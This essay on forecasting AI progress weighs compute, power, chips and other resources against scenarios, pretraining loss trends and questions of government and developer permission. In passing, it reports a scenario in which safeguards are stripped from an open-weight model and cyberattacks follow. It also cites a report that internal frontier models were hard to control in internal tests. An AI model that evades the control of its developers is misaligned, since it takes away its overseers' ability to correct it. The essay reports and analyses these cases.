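*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of extremely fast progress, came closer than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They expect growth in training compute and human research labour to slow, though it is too early to test this. They expect progress to slow as well, unless AI's own contribution to research makes up the difference.

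Forecasters did better on slow-moving parts of the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, predicted that physical research would advance less than digital research, partly because any drug approved by 2030 would already have to be in development. This year's advances in mathematics and the growing backlogs in laboratories fit that prediction. Lead times seem to predict where AI's effects will come late better than chip counts predict how capable AI will become.

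### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss figures are a more direct test because they measure prediction error, which scaling laws relate to compute and data. Raschka explains that researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results.

Cotra and Denain examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

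Steady growth in compute cannot explain this, because under the scaling laws each further fall should be smaller. Either OpenAI's methods improved suddenly or it started putting much more compute into pretraining.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by an anonymous forum user, suggests that both happened at once. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The earlier figures also fit this account, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

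If gw is right, the rapid fall is a one-off catch-up and should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If better algorithms explain most of it, perhaps with help from automated research, it could continue. The chart Raschka would like to see, of loss against training compute, would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI has published only dates. The measurements may also be misleading, because OpenAI used a small sample of text and changed how its models divide text into tokens along the way.

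From 2023 to 2025, loss barely moved while AI became far more capable, mostly through reinforcement learning and reasoning. Loss then fell sharply without a matching jump in the world's supply of chips. Total compute was a poor guide for forecasting in both periods because the important change was in how OpenAI used it.

### One slowdown, two futures

Scenario writers treat resources in different ways. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds five futures from six uncertainties. It counts limits on compute and data as part of the uncertainty about capability, so a shortage mostly appears as slower technical progress, though it says that compute, data, energy and infrastructure could also hold back widespread use in many of its futures. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, states its resource assumptions at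 the start of each of five scenarios and then gives each scenario two endings. The qualitative model in *AI Sovereignty* instead has a country's resources grow along an S-shaped curve during the scenario.

Two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", start from nearly the same slowdown. In both, a shortage of compute slows progress after 2028, and AI scores 1 out of 5 for capability. In Slow Burn, which scores 4 for security, the public distrusts AI, organisations give it little autonomy, and defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, compute is so scarce that businesses turn to cheap open-weight models. Access spreads widely, Chinese systems become standard in much of the world, and attackers gain the advantage, which leaves the security score at 2.

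The same resources can lead to both broad and narrow access. Suppose the world stops adding chips in 2028, but better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given task by two-thirds each year. By 2030, the same chips can do nine times as much work as in 2028.

If many developers release their weights and compete on price, the chips can serve nine times as many people with models as good as those of 2028. Small firms, poorer countries and criminals all benefit. If a few developers keep their models closed, they may prefer to run agents that each use nine times as much computing as before, for the customers who pay most. In that case, no additional person gets access, and most of the gain goes to the developers and their richest customers. The two futures have the same chips, power and algorithms but differ in ownership, prices and rules, which a list of resources doesn't include.

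Sometimes outcomes differ even when the resources and rules are the same. In CFG's "Plateau", developers run short of good data and investors lose interest, so the leading company gambles on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people gradually find good uses for cheaper systems. In the other, it succeeds, an open-weight rival catches up within four months, and someone removes the safeguards, which sets off a wave of cyberattacks.

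The Plateau scenario was nearly right that the largest public models would pass 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, but badly wrong that progress would level off by late 2026. Although CFG did not offer the scenario as a prediction, the mismatch illustrates how little we can infer about capability from a compute figure alone.

### The limits-to-growth argument

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model to argue that exponential growth on a finite planet would lead to overshoot, in which the economy grows past what the planet can sustain and then declines. The argument depends on rapid growth, a limit and a delay before people respond to the limit, and AI has all three.

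Suppose demand for computing doubles every year and companies order capacity two years ahead. If demand suddenly stops growing, the capacity already on order will bring the total to four times what customers want. With yearly growth of g and a delay of d years, the excess is

g^d

At threefold growth, it would be nine times. These are upper limits because companies can cancel some orders, but money already spent is hard to recover.

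A limit is hard to see in time when growth follows an S-shaped curve. In the simplest version of the curve, a resource that has reached 10% of its limit still has a percentage growth rate 90% as high as at the start, and that difference is smaller than the error in most estimates of AI chips. If the resource began by doubling every year, it would go from 10% to half of its limit in about three years, and many data centres take nearly that long to build.

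Economists replied to the 1972 study that rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource and find substitutes for it. This partly holds for AI. In Epoch AI's calculation, training compute grows 5,000-fold over six years while the power it requires grows only 200-fold. But that still means power multiplies by about 2.4 a year. At that pace, a single training run would need about 500 GW by 2035, more than the average output of all American power stations in 2023. Efficiency would have to improve much faster, or the growth of training runs would have to slow.

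Growth in training compute could slow without collapsing. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that AI companies will reach about 10 GW each around 2029 to 2031, at a cost of roughly $100 billion a year. After that, training compute would grow little faster than chips become cheaper. Anthropic's annualized revenue is already about two-thirds of that sum, so spending that much is plausible for the largest companies.

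Substitution works best for things that companies buy in markets, such as copper or electricity. It does less to protect an aquifer that refills over centuries, or lenders who financed a data centre that nobody needs. AI is therefore more likely to overshoot in finance, and in water use in a few dry places, than to exhaust the world's materials.

### Objections to the framework

Critics could object that the eight resources are not comparable. Gallium, electricians and a five-year wait have little in common, capital is mostly used to buy the other resources, and nobody can supply more time. The best reply is that all eight can be judged by whether relieving a shortage would let people build or use more AI in the same year. In 2023, more chip packaging capacity would have done so, but more electricity would not. This test can identify a binding constraint, but it does not allow constraints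 to be added together. A formal model would probably work better if it treated time as the lead time of each of the other seven resources.

The eight also lack a common unit, so it is hard to say whether a shortage of memory matters more than a shortage of water. Even compute has no single measure, since capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. But for narrower questions, there is often a usable unit. Epoch AI's 2030 study compared power, chips, data and latency by the size of training run each would allow. For the owner of a one-gigawatt site that must earn $9.6 billion a year, each month of delay costs about $800 million, whether the site is missing a transformer or a permit. Neither training-run size nor the cost of delay measures the harm to a town whose wells run low.

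A more serious objection is that limiting AI development may not limit the harm AI does. In Open Frontier, progress slows and attacks get worse. People can keep misusing models they have already downloaded even if factories stop making chips. Limiting one input can also push developers towards another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries such a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

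The framework is relevant to some kinds of harm because resources affect them, but scarcity should not be treated as a measure of safety. A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a dangerous model can run at once, and delays may give defenders time to repair their systems.

The framework also leaves out permission, trust and safety, which can matter too. In 2026, the American government began to require a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A foreign customer could then lose access to models that were already running, without a shortage of any of the eight resources.

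Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Until then, most delays had come from shortages of things that money could eventually buy. No quantity of chips or electricity would settle whether a model is safe to release, though more compute and researchers for safety testing might help.

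One reply is that permission often works through the resources already on the list. A refused permit causes a delay, and an export rule causes a shortage of chips. This fits Oracle's pipeline in New Mexico well enough, but not Anthropic's licence or a model that its own developers are afraid to release.

Permission from governments and developers behaves too differently from a resource to belong on the same list. Nobody uses it up, and a government can grant or withdraw it in a day, so past growth and lead times are little help in predicting it. Forecasters can reasonably use the eight resources to estimate what companies will be able to build. To estimate what the public will be able to use, they need to judge separately what governments and developers will allow. On the evidence of 2026, that judgement could change a forecast more than another year's data on chips.
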